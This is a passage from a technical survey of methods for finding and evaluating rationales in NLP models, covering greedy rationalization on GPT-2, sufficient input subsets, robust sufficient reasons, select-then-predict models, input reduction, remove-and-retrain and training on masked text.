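Suppose the model has predicted "bark" and the rationale contains only the word "dogs". Adding "and" gives "bark" a probability of 0.03, "The" gives 0.04, "hungry" gives 0.13 and "loud" gives 0.41. The method keeps "loud" and checks whether "bark" is now the most likely word. If not, it searches for another word to add to "loud" and "dogs". It needs only the model's output probabilities. In practice, Vafa and colleagues start from the token just before the predicted one, because a transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2) computes its prediction at that position.

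The search takes little compute because the inputs are short. A rationale of $m$ tokens takes $m$ rounds of at most $t$ runs each, and a transformer's compute per run grows with the square of the input length, so the total is on the order of $m^3 t$. For a context of 1,000 tokens and a rationale of 10, that is a million units, the same as the $t^2$ needed to run the model once on the full context. On a set of short test prompts, greedy search took 0.30 seconds per rationale with the largest model tested. Trying every subset in order of size took more than a minute, even though it was timed only on prompts whose best rationale had six tokens or fewer.

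Greedy search can miss the smallest subset when words matter only in combination. For example, a classifier might output "positive" at 3 points or more. Two of the words add 3 points together but nothing separately, and three other words add 1 point each. Neither word of the pair raises the score on its own, so the search adds a 1-point word in each of the first three rounds and ends with three words when two would have been enough.

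### Deleting from the full text

Searching in the opposite direction, by deleting words from the full text, solves that example. The full text scores 6 points, and deleting a 1-point word lowers the score less than deleting one word of the pair. The search therefore deletes the three weak words first and keeps the pair.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, chose this direction for exactly that reason, since a model that still has most of the text can show how its words interact. They call the result a sufficient input subset. Their method covers decisions of the form $f(x) \ge \tau$, where $f$ is the model's output and $\tau$ is a threshold, and it replaces a word with the average of all word embeddings instead of deleting it. It works as follows:

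1. Mask the word whose loss leaves $f$ highest, then repeat with the remaining words until every word is masked, recording the order.
2. Restore words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until $f$ reaches $\tau$ again. The restored words are a sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset for good and search the rest of the text for another, until the rest no longer reaches $\tau$.

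Masking continues after $f$ has dropped below the threshold because the output sometimes recovers as more of the input is masked. In one experiment with images of handwritten digits, stopping at the first dip would have returned a much larger subset than necessary.

The third step deals with redundancy, which a search for a single smallest subset ignores. If a text contains several separate pieces of evidence, the method returns several subsets, and masking all of them is certain to change the decision unless they make up the whole text. The subsets can't share words, so if two pieces of evidence depend on the same "not", only one of them can include it. The method returns nothing when a fully masked text reaches the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a default class, because no particular part of the text is then responsible for the prediction.

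Each subset is minimal because masking any one of its words would bring $f$ below $\tau$. Greedy rationalization doesn't guarantee this, because a word it picks early can become unnecessary once it has added later words. But a minimal subset may not be the smallest, and deletion can miss a smaller one. Suppose a classifier's score is the larger of two totals: 3 points for one strong word, or 1.5 points for each word in a group of three. The group supplies 4.5 points in the full text, so deleting the strong word doesn't lower the score, and the search deletes it first. The search ends with two words of the group, while a search that started with no words and added them would have found the strong word immediately.

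Deletion also takes more computation. For a text of 500 words, a single sweep takes $500 + 499 + \dots + 1 = 125{,}250$ runs, most of them on long inputs. Building up a ten-word rationale takes about 5,000 runs on ten words or fewer.

Carter and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts a beer's aroma rating from a review. The median rationale covered only 3.9% of the text, and the longest covered 17.3%. They also ranked words with other attribution methods and added them in that order until the prediction reached the same threshold. With LIME, this took a median of 7.2% of the text and in one case 84%. The closest alternative, ranking words by their individual effect on the prediction, took 5.1%.

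For some of these reviews, annotators had marked the sentences about aroma. Carter and colleagues computed $f(x_S) - f(x)$ for the marked sentences, which is the sufficiency score with its sign reversed. The results varied widely, and the marked sentences were often not enough to keep the decision. In one review, the prediction fell from 0.93 to 0.62, below the threshold of 0.85. The model's rationales lay inside the marked sentences more often when those sentences were sufficient (a correlation of 0.49). At least in this dataset, the model's rationales differed from the human annotations partly because the model depended on text outside the marked sentences.

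Two networks with nearly the same accuracy also needed different words to keep their predictions. A subset that was enough for one was typically not enough for the other, and only the simpler network, which responds mostly to short phrases, produced one-word rationales such as "delicious". Human annotations of a review are the same for both networks, so they can't match both networks' rationales equally well.

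### Greedy rationales on GPT-2

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on incomplete texts, then tested their method on it. Much larger models may behave differently.

One experiment used prompts with a known clue. In a typical prompt, the narrator lands in Japan, mentions a bad dream in parentheses, and then talks about staying in the capital. GPT-2 completes the prompt with "Tokyo". The remark about the dream is a distractor, and the researchers kept only prompts for which the model gave the same answer without it. A good rationale should therefore contain "Japan" and nothing from the parentheses.

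Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 to 38.0 for the methods based on gradients and attention. On the 40 prompts where an exhaustive search was feasible, greedy rationales were 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible, while those from the other methods were 2.6 to 7.4 times as long. Nearly every rationale from every method contained the clue, but only 43% of the greedy rationales, and at most 13% of those from any other method, were free of distractor tokens.

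The greedy search did best at the task it was designed for. It also led on distractors, partly because its rationales were shorter and so had fewer chances to include an irrelevant word. A more worrying result is that 57% of its rationales still contained a word from the distractor. Those words were unnecessary for GPT-2's prediction when the rest of the prompt was present. With most of the context missing, an irrelevant word may still move the right answer into first place, and the search will then include that word in the rationale.

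A translation experiment gave a similarly mixed result. The researchers joined pairs of German and English sentences that were unrelated to each other, so no word from one pair should appear in a rationale for the other. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 German words from the wrong pair, compared with 0.40 for the next best method, which was based on gradients. However, 9% of the greedy rationales contained at least one such word, compared with 6% for the gradient method.

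To compare the model's rationales with human ones, Vafa and colleagues used 107 passages from Lambada, a collection of narrative texts whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. One annotator ranked 15 words by how useful they were for guessing the last word. Another saw these words one at a time and guessed after each. The words shown up to the first correct guess became the human rationale, which averaged 6.0 words. These annotations suit the comparison unusually well because they had to contain enough words for a person to guess the last word, the same requirement the model's rationale had to meet for the model.

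If $M$ is the model's rationale and $H$ the human one, the two measures of overlap are

$$\text{IOU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M| + |H|}$$

IOU stands for intersection-over-union. Both are 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

| Method | Average length in tokens | IOU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
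| Attention, averaged over all layers | 48.7 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norms | 60.2 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Greedy rationales overlapped most with the human annotations, but the overlap was still low, partly because the two differ in length. If a human rationale has 6 tokens and the greedy one has 18, F1 can't exceed 0.5, even when all 6 are shared. An F1 of 0.35 at those lengths would mean about 4 shared tokens. One of these is shared by design, because the annotators had to rank the word before the blank first and the greedy search also starts there.

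The annotators agreed with each other much better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.63. Kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance, so it isn't the same measure as F1. For two sets of sizes $a$ and $b$ that share $c$ of a passage's $n$ tokens, it works out as

$$\kappa = \frac{2(nc - ab)}{n(a+b) - 2ab}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $2c/(a+b)$, which is F1. With about six marked words in a passage of 70 or more, the two measures are close enough for a rough comparison, and the gap between 0.63 and 0.35 is large. However, the kappa comes from only about 16 passages, 15% of the total.

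The ranking of the methods also depends on when they stop. After five tokens, averaged attention matched human annotations better than greedy rationalization did. It did worse in the final comparison because it needed dozens more tokens before GPT-2 gave the same prediction. So even within the first five tokens, the words that best matched human annotations differed from those that restored the prediction most efficiently.

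### Fixing the prediction whatever the other words are

So far, a rationale has had to keep the prediction when the other words are absent, or when one particular filler replaces them. A stricter requirement is that the prediction should stay the same whatever the other words are. Bassan, Eliav and Gur distinguish three versions. A *baseline* sufficient reason keeps the prediction when a fixed filler replaces everything else, as in the method of Carter and colleagues. A *robust* one, $S$, keeps it for every replacement $z$ from some permitted range $B$:

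$$\forall z \in B:\quad \arg\max_j f(x_S; z_{\bar S})_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

Here $(x_S; z_{\bar S})$ is an input with the original values in $S$ and replacements everywhere else. A *probabilistic* one keeps the prediction with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the replacements come from a distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[\arg\max_j f(z)_j = \arg\max_j f(x)_j \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

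The literature has several names for subsets with such guarantees. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists "abductive explanation", "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason".

On text, a stricter guarantee can force a rationale to include words that the model ignores. Suppose the invented classifier also subtracts 5 from the log-odds if the word "boring" appears. In a 100-word review with "Spielberg", "moving" and "superbly", the log-odds are 4, and replacing any other word with "boring" would lower them to −1. If replacements can be any word, the only robust sufficient reason is the entire review, because any word left out of the rationale could be replaced with "boring".

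The probabilistic version reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If each random replacement has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being "boring", keeping the three important words and replacing the other 97 preserves the label about 91% of the time. To reach 95%, a rationale can leave at most 51 positions free, so it must keep at least 49 words. At least 46 of those have no effect on the original prediction and are included only to keep "boring" out of their positions.

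These versions are also harder to compute. With a fixed filler, you can test a subset by running the model once. To show that a subset is robust, you have to rule out every replacement that would change the prediction, which is a hard problem for neural networks. You may also have to do this for many subsets. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest robust or probabilistic sufficient reason belongs to complexity classes that experts believe are harder than NP.

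They therefore train a classifier to output a rationale together with its prediction, a method they call sufficient subset training. The network reads the whole text, predicts a label and gives each token a number between 0 and 1. Tokens at 0.5 or above form the rationale. The network then runs again on a copy in which fillers replace the other tokens, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

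where $L_{\text{pred}}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{faith}}$ penalises a different prediction on the copy, and $L_{\text{card}}$ penalises long rationales. The weights $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance between them.

They tested this with BERT, a pretrained language model, on film reviews and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. The fillers were either BERT's mask token or random words. For comparison, they applied sufficient input subsets and Anchors to ordinary classifiers. Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, looks for a sufficient subset by sampling replacements. The table gives the average size of the rationales and the share that kept the prediction with each filler.

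| Method | Reviews: size | Kept, mask token | Kept, random words | Pairs: size | Kept, mask token | Kept, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 10% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| Sufficient input subsets | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| Subset training, mask token | 29.0% | 98.1% | – | 39% | 95.9% | – |
| Subset training, random words | 49.7% | – | 95.7% | 53.7% | – | 95.4% |

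The clearest gain is speed. A trained network produces its rationale in about a millisecond, while finding a sufficient input subset took 15 seconds per review. Anchors took 22 seconds, but ran past a ten-minute limit on a fifth of the reviews. The network's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and training took about twice as much computation. On the sentence pairs, its rationales kept the prediction far more often than sufficient input subsets did, but were three to four times as long. On the reviews, with the mask token, they were also longer and kept the prediction only marginally more often.

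In the Anchors row, the same tiny rationales kept the prediction for 89% of reviews when random words filled the gaps, but for only 40% when mask tokens did. Whether a rationale is sufficient therefore depends on the filler, which any claim of sufficiency needs to specify.

The rationales of about 50% also may not show how much of the input the prediction needs. In an experiment on digit images, Bassan, Eliav and Gur found that when the penalty on length was close to zero, the network kept choosing about half of the input. They believe that the part of the network that selects features had barely changed from its random starting state, and that an arbitrary half was probably sufficient anyway. The sizes for random words on text are close to that default. They could be what this stricter test requires, as in the "boring" example, but only a comparison with randomly chosen halves would tell.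 Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, applied the same training to event logs from banks and IT support. They also report that it produced explanations faster than Anchors did, and that the explanations were sufficient more often.

All these percentages come from trying replacements, so a replacement that nobody tried could still change the prediction. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It studies models that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one for each input feature. The features can therefore be ranked by how far a change in each could push the total towards the other class, and verification software then needs only a few proofs to find the smallest robust subset. On three sets of medical and financial records, the subsets had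 about four to six features and each took from 36 seconds to over five minutes to find. Replacing the proofs with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the search to under seven seconds and gave smaller subsets, but only 31% of them on one dataset and 25% on another were sufficient.

The shortcut depends on additive structure, which a model that handles "not good" correctly doesn't have. For general networks, *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes robust subsets for image classifiers by proving that whole batches of pixels are irrelevant at once. For a simple digit classifier, the subsets contained about 224 of the 784 pixels and took 14 seconds per image to compute. They are minimal but not necessarily the smallest, and the guarantee covers only slight changes to the other pixels, not the complete replacement that occurs when one word is swapped for another. La Malfa and colleagues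 (2021) computed robust explanations for text, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur list their work among methods for small networks.

### Models that select first and predict afterwards

It is also possible to build a model that never predicts from the full text. In a select-then-predict model, a selector reads everything and picks some tokens, and a predictor sees only those tokens and outputs the label. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola built an early version in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). As Vafa and colleagues summarise the approach, the two parts usually train together to maximise

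$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{S \sim q(S \mid x,y)}\bigl[\log p(y \mid x_S) - \lambda |S|\bigr]$$

where $q$ is the selector, $p$ is the predictor and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each selected token. The first term rewards a confident correct prediction and the second rewards a short rationale.

Vafa and colleagues prove that, for a given predictor, the best selector always picks the same subset $S$ for a given text, the one that minimises $\lambda|S| - \log p(y \mid x_S)$. This is close to their own search for the smallest subset that keeps the prediction, except that it trades the label's probability against length. If the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.5 with no words and 0.95 with the best single word, that word improves the log-probability by 0.64. Any $\lambda$ above 0.64 then makes the empty rationale the best one. Empty rationales occur in practice, which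 is why Vafa and colleagues strictly require the rationale to keep the prediction.

These models are attractive because their rationales are faithful by construction, as the title of *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) suggests. The predictor receives only the rationale, so nobody needs a deletion test to infer which words it could have relied on. For the same reason, its sufficiency score is automatically zero.

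This guarantee applies only to the model that has the selector built in. If a hospital already uses an ordinary classifier and someone trains a select-then-predict model on the same records, the rationales explain the new model. The old classifier took the full records as input and may have relied on other words, even if the two models always agree on the label. The approach is also hard to apply to language models, where every token needs its own rationale. A transformer shares its internal representations between positions, so words outside one token's rationale would still affect its prediction through the representations at other positions. Preventing this would require computation that grows with the cube of the text's length.

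Even for the new model, the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole text, so its choice of tokens can carry information that the tokens themselves don't, as in the code of first and last words that Yu and colleagues described. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues raise the same objection in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), arguing that interpretability methods can "learn to encode predictions in their interpretations".

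The length penalty favors such codes. Take $\lambda = 0.1$ and suppose that five informative words let the predictor give the correct label a probability of 0.95. The objective is then $\log 0.95 - 0.5 = -0.55$. If the selector can work out the label equally well and signals it with the position of a single word, the objective is $\log 0.95 - 0.1 = -0.15$. The code scores higher even though the selected word may be meaningless. A code that selects nothing for negative texts and one word for positive ones has an even smaller average penalty. With either code, the selector classifies the text itself using all the words, and the rationale doesn't show how.

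The code works only if the predictor learns to interpret it, which can happen when the selector and predictor train together. A predictor trained on randomly chosen subsets has no code to learn. Vafa and colleagues credit Jethani and colleagues with showing that, in the ideal case, such training gives every subset the probability that its words warrant. The selector can still read a whole review, decide that it is positive and select the three most strongly positive words. Those words would be real evidence for the label, but they would not reveal why the selector chose them.

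## How models behave on text with words removed

Some predictors are trained on random subsets of words, but most classifiers are trained only on whole reviews or sentences. Researchers then test a rationale by running the classifier on two or three disconnected words. The result is informative only if the model's output on a fragment shows how it processed the full text.

### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, put this premise under strain with a procedure called input reduction. It scores each word $x_i$ by how much the probability of the predicted class $y$ falls without it:

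$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

The procedure repeatedly deletes the lowest-scoring word and rescores the rest for as long as the prediction stays the same, so the words left form a rationale that preserves the prediction. To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated the scores from the gradient, which led to the same deletions as the exact calculation. They also followed several deletion paths at once to find the shortest fragment they could.

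The experiments used three tasks, each with two inputs, and shortened only one input. In SQuAD, a model answers a question by picking out a span of a paragraph. The experiments shortened the question and required the model to pick exactly the same span as before. In SNLI, they shortened the second sentence of each pair. In VQA, a model answers a question about a picture, and they shortened the question. The models were recurrent networks, an older design than BERT or GPT-2.

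On average, 2.3 words of the question remained in SQuAD and VQA, and 1.5 words of the sentence in SNLI. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. For the SQuAD question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" was left, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Feng and colleagues then took 200 examples per task that the model had got right. They showed the originals to one group of crowd workers and the fragments to another.

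| Task | People's accuracy on originals | People's accuracy on fragments |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The neutral pairs barely changed, perhaps because "neutral" is the sensible answer when there is no evidence either way. In another experiment, workers chose between a fragment and a random selection of the same number of words. They picked the fragment between 42% and 62% of the time, not far from the 50% expected by chance.

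### Two readings of a fragment

One reading is that the fragment shows what the model relied on, which was very little. Some of the evidence supports this. Another SQuAD question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", about a paragraph that names two teams and two practice grounds. After "Broncos" was removed first, the model still gave the right answer with almost the same confidence, although the question no longer mentioned a team. A question with one missing word isn't very strange text, so unfamiliar input is unlikely to explain this result. Feng and colleagues attribute it to the model rather than the method, since the gradient correctly indicated that "Broncos" hardly mattered to the prediction.

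Feng and colleagues also gave 150 SNLI fragments to a network with a different design, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. This suggests that the fragments don't just exploit quirks of one network, but it isn't decisive, because inputs designed to fool one network often fool others. SNLI also has known artifacts that let a model learn the task from the second sentence alone, so a single word from that sentence may be real evidence within that dataset.

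The fragment may instead show only that the model behaves erratically on text unlike its training data. Training rewards confident answers on complete inputs and doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. Feng and colleagues got similar fragments from earlier stages of training, so overfitting at the end of training can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the importance scores change sharply as words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word after one deletion and the least important after the next. Late in the process, the scores used to choose the next word to remove may therefore have little to do with the original question.

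Both interpretations can be true of the same example. The deletion of "Broncos" is good evidence about how the model processes that question, but the model's answer to "did" alone is much weaker evidence.

### Why unfamiliar text is a problem

An input is out-of-distribution if it doesn't come from the distribution that produced the training data. The usual objection to testing on such inputs is that nobody can tell whether performance dropped because information was missing or because the text looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this objection too weak. They argue that, for a single trained model, removing the words is clearly what changed the output, and that a model familiar with the fragments would be a different model.

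Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs that the data didn't cover, the output depends heavily on other things, such as the network's random starting weights. Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To test a word's importance, you replace it with the mask token, so the comparison is always with the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data.

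Suppose two training runs produce models that both assign "positive" a probability of 0.95 when the input is "superb". When a mask token replaces the word, the first model happens to assign 0.2 and the second 0.9. The comprehensiveness score of "superb" is then 0.75 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. Both scores are correct measurements, but they differ by chance, and both models learned the same thing about "superb".

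Feng and colleagues tried to remove the misplaced confidence by fine-tuning their models on the fragments as well as on regular examples. They maximized

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\bigl(f(y \mid \tilde x)\bigr)$$

where $\tilde x$ is a fragment and $H$ is entropy, so the second term rewards uncertainty about fragments. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. New fragments from the fine-tuned models were longer, at 5.0 words instead of 2.3 for SQuAD, and people's F1 on them rose from 31.7 to 51.6. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on the neutral pairs fell by two points. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened inputs made no difference to the length of the fragments.

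Penalizing a model during training for confidence on the fragments that input reduction found makes later fragments more sensible, but the training objective partly imposes this improvement. The penalty applies to all the fragments found, even if some contained the cues that the original model used.

### Retraining on the reduced inputs

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a more drastic remedy, remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). An attribution method ranks the features of every example. The researcher removes the top-ranked share from the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on reduced inputs, the reduced test inputs are no longer outside its training distribution. If accuracy falls, the removed features contained information that the others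 lacked. If several features are completely redundant with each other, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed, a limitation that comprehensiveness shares.

These experiments take a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five times for every combination of method and removal level. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight methods at five levels with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. Because of the number of runs, it uses a collection of small images instead of the much larger ImageNet.

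A bigger problem is that ROAR tests retrained models instead of the original. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that this makes it more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. For example, the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting". If you deleted that word from every message, a new classifier could learn from "Host" or from the actual topic, and accuracy might barely fall. ROAR would then give a low score to an explanation that was right about the original classifier.

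ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered attribution maps for images without using the model or the data. The changes couldn't add any information about the model, yet they often improved the score. Song and colleagues attribute this to ROAR's bias toward blurry masks.

### Training on text with gaps

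It is also possible to keep one model and train it on incomplete text from the start, or fine-tune it on such text before explaining it. For a language model, Vafa and colleagues can say exactly what a sensible output on a fragment would be. If the second of three tokens is missing, the prediction for the third should average over everything that the second could have been:

$$p(y_3 \mid y_1) = \sum_k f(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2 = k)\, f(y_2 = k \mid y_1)$$

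Computing this average for every fragment would take far too long. Running the model directly on the fragment is faster, but an ordinary model's output may be far from the average.

Vafa and colleagues tested how models handle missing tokens using an artificial language in which every text is 17 random bits, an equals sign, and the majority bit. A model that sees only a single 1 should give "1" a probability of about 0.60 as the final token, and one that sees only three 1s should give it about 0.79. The researchers trained one small model on complete strings and another on strings with randomly dropped tokens. The two did equally well on complete strings, but on fragments the first was overconfident because it didn't account for the missing bits, while the second came close to the correct probabilities.

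GPT-2 has a similar fault. When its only input is "the", at any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word is "the" again. Fine-tuning on incomplete text fixed this, but it mattered how the tokens were chosen. If you pick subsets of GPT-2's 1,024-token context uniformly at random, 99% of them contain between 464 and 560 tokens. The chance of getting fewer than ten is below $10^{-284}$, so the model would effectively never train on anything as short as a rationale. Vafa and colleagues therefore used the full context half the time and otherwise drew the subset's length first, with every length equally likely. The fine-tuning took 15 hours on one GPU and did not make GPT-2 worse at predicting complete text.

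On prompts with a distractor, such as one about a bad dream, the fine-tuning also shortened greedy rationales from an average of 13.1 tokens to 7.1. The share of rationales without any distractor tokens rose from 30% to 43%.

Familiarity with fragments made these rationales shorter, whereas the fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues made theirs longer. The two results are compatible. An overconfident classifier with three labels will keep its label on almost any input, so its rationales come out too short. A language model must rank one word above tens of thousands of others, and if it predicts poorly from a fragment, the search has to add more words before the right one ranks first. In both cases, the length of a rationale from an ordinary model partly reflects how that model behaves on unfamiliar text.

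Hase and colleagues applied the same idea to classifiers. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on text with randomly removed words by up to 22.9 points.

The method of removal also affected the accuracy of models trained only on complete text. When the same tokens were removed from short film-review sentences, BERT's accuracy fell by up to 10.5 points more if their embeddings were replaced with zeros than if the tokens were replaced with the mask token. Training on text with tokens removed almost eliminated such differences.

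The table shows how much familiarity changes the scores. It lists the best scores Hase and colleagues found by trying random subsets, typically with a limit of 1,000 model runs per explanation. All numbers are in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained on gaps | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
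| SNLI | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | −0.6 | −2.5 | 55.8 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | −17.1 | −12.7 | 42.8 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | −1.5 | −1.2 | 32.5 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | −7.4 | −6.0 | 35.3 | 22.2 |

On SNLI, the ordinary model was slightly more confident on the best random subsets than on the full text, while the model trained on text with gaps was 15 points less confident. Much of the apparent sufficiency of fragments on SNLI therefore seems to come from the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with such text. On the other four datasets, sufficiency differed by less than five points between the two models. These datasets pair a document with a query, and Hase and colleagues left the query whole, which may have kept the inputs closer to ordinary text. Comprehensiveness was 13 to 24 points lower for the model trained on gaps on all four. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs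 make it easier to find subsets that push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the difference in scores could also come from the two models relying on different parts of the text.

Normalized scores use the empty input as their baseline. When every token was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label. Their probabilities for an empty text are therefore close to arbitrary, and subtracting them from a score, as null-difference normalization does, may add noise. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), which reports this result, also describes a training recipe that leaves half of each batch intact and masks a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. Models trained this way behaved sensibly on fully masked input, but they needed up to about twice as many passes over the data, and training was unstable on two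 of the tasks.

Even if a model were trained perfectly on text with words removed, sufficiency would measure only how much the rationale reveals about the label in the data. Two models that compute their answers quite differently would get identical scores, so sufficiency alone could not establish that a rationale is faithful to a model's computation.

### Softer and more fluent removal

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), Zhao and Aletras compute soft scores by changing each token to a degree that depends on its importance score, so a moderately important token is only partly removed. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) uses both soft scores and scores based on complete removal, and describes the soft ones as more robust.

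The method needs no cut-off but, like an average over several cut-offs, it doesn't evaluate the specific words highlighted for a reader. Partly altered tokens aren't normal input for the model either.

Another option is to fill the gaps with other words, so that the model always gets fluent text. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) does this for LIME. A large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeps the chosen words unchanged and writes new ones into the gaps. It produces 20 variants of each text, half meant to preserve the predicted label and half meant to change it. The 150 test explanations took about 58 minutes, or 23 seconds each.

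Mihaila and colleagues compared the resulting scores with human rationales using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a human-marked token scores higher than an unmarked one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.510 | 0.681 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 0.336 | 0.627 |
| CoLA (grammatical errors) | 0.255 | 0.598 |

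The paper calls this score fidelity, but it measures plausibility. The baseline scores are also odd. LIME's 0.255 means that it consistently ranked unmarked tokens above marked ones, and reversing its ranking would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's score. Something more systematic than noise from broken sentences must be causing this.

Fluent fillers are also flawed, because they add evidence. If replacing "terrible" with "great" changes the prediction, the new word contributed to the change as much as the loss of the old one. Hase and colleagues tested a related method that averages predictions over plausible fillers from a language model, and its accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than that of the best removal method.

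### Familiarity as a condition of validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation by two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation's scores to correctly predict the effect of an intervention, such as masking a token. Validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs altered in that way, or explicitly regularized for them. By this standard, masking tokens in a model trained on masked text meets the validity condition, but input reduction on an ordinary question-answering model does not, however striking the result.

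Their company, Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B to meet such conditions. It learns to restore masked tokens in text that is anywhere from unmasked to fully masked, so text with gaps is its normal input. Madsen and colleagues report that it comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the company's own figures, and the model has other unusual components, so the comparison doesn't show how much masking alone affects performance.

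Validity is a reasonable minimum, but it is too easy to meet. Picking subsets of GPT-2's context uniformly at random would include every possible rationale in the training scheme, but the model would almost never be trained on a short one. Training on fragments also doesn't guarantee that a model treats them as it treats whole texts. The rigged system that Hsia and colleagues built included a classifier trained on fragments so that the system could handle them differently.

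### Raising scores and comparing models

The rigged system could raise its scores so much because rationales, leftover text and whole texts look very different from one another. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a pair of measures that use a separate evaluator model trained on random subsets of the input. EVAL-X was meant to catch explanations that encode the label, but they could inflate its scores arbitrarily with a simple method that encodes the label. Hase and colleagues object to EVAL-X because a separate evaluator may not reflect the model being explained.

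Explanation scores can mislead even when nobody manipulates them. On BoolQ, the ordinary model reached a comprehensiveness of 55.8, and the model trained on text with words removed reached 31.6. A developer who used this score to find the model with better explanations would choose the ordinary one, whose behavior on incomplete text is less determined by its training data. Hase and colleagues explicitly warn against choosing models this way.

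The same data show why raw scores are a poor basis for comparing models. LIME's comprehensiveness on BoolQ was 52.0 for the ordinary model and 36.3 for the one trained on text with gaps, while the best scores that Hase and colleagues found with any method were 72.8 and 47.8. LIME therefore achieved 71% of the best known score for the ordinary model and 76% for the other, which reverses the order. This calculation is a rough version of the correction that Edin and colleagues propose, which also accounts for the lowest attainable score. They call for faster measures that still allow comparisons between models.

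*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness* divides each score by the score of a random baseline, which takes much less computation. The ratio shows whether an explanation does better than chance, but it doesn't correct for differences in the highest attainable score.

These differences may also affect comparisons between models of different sizes. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, describe a study by Heyen and colleagues that applied LIME to four versions of one model, with 22 to 304 million parameters. The larger model's explanations scored as more faithful on other measures, but not on comprehensiveness. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that the comprehensiveness score may be at fault. Different attainable limits could produce this disagreement, but checking would require computing the limits for all four versions.

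## What DeYoung et al. (2020) measured and found

DeYoung and colleagues released ERASER (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning) as a preprint in 2019 and published it in July 2020 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

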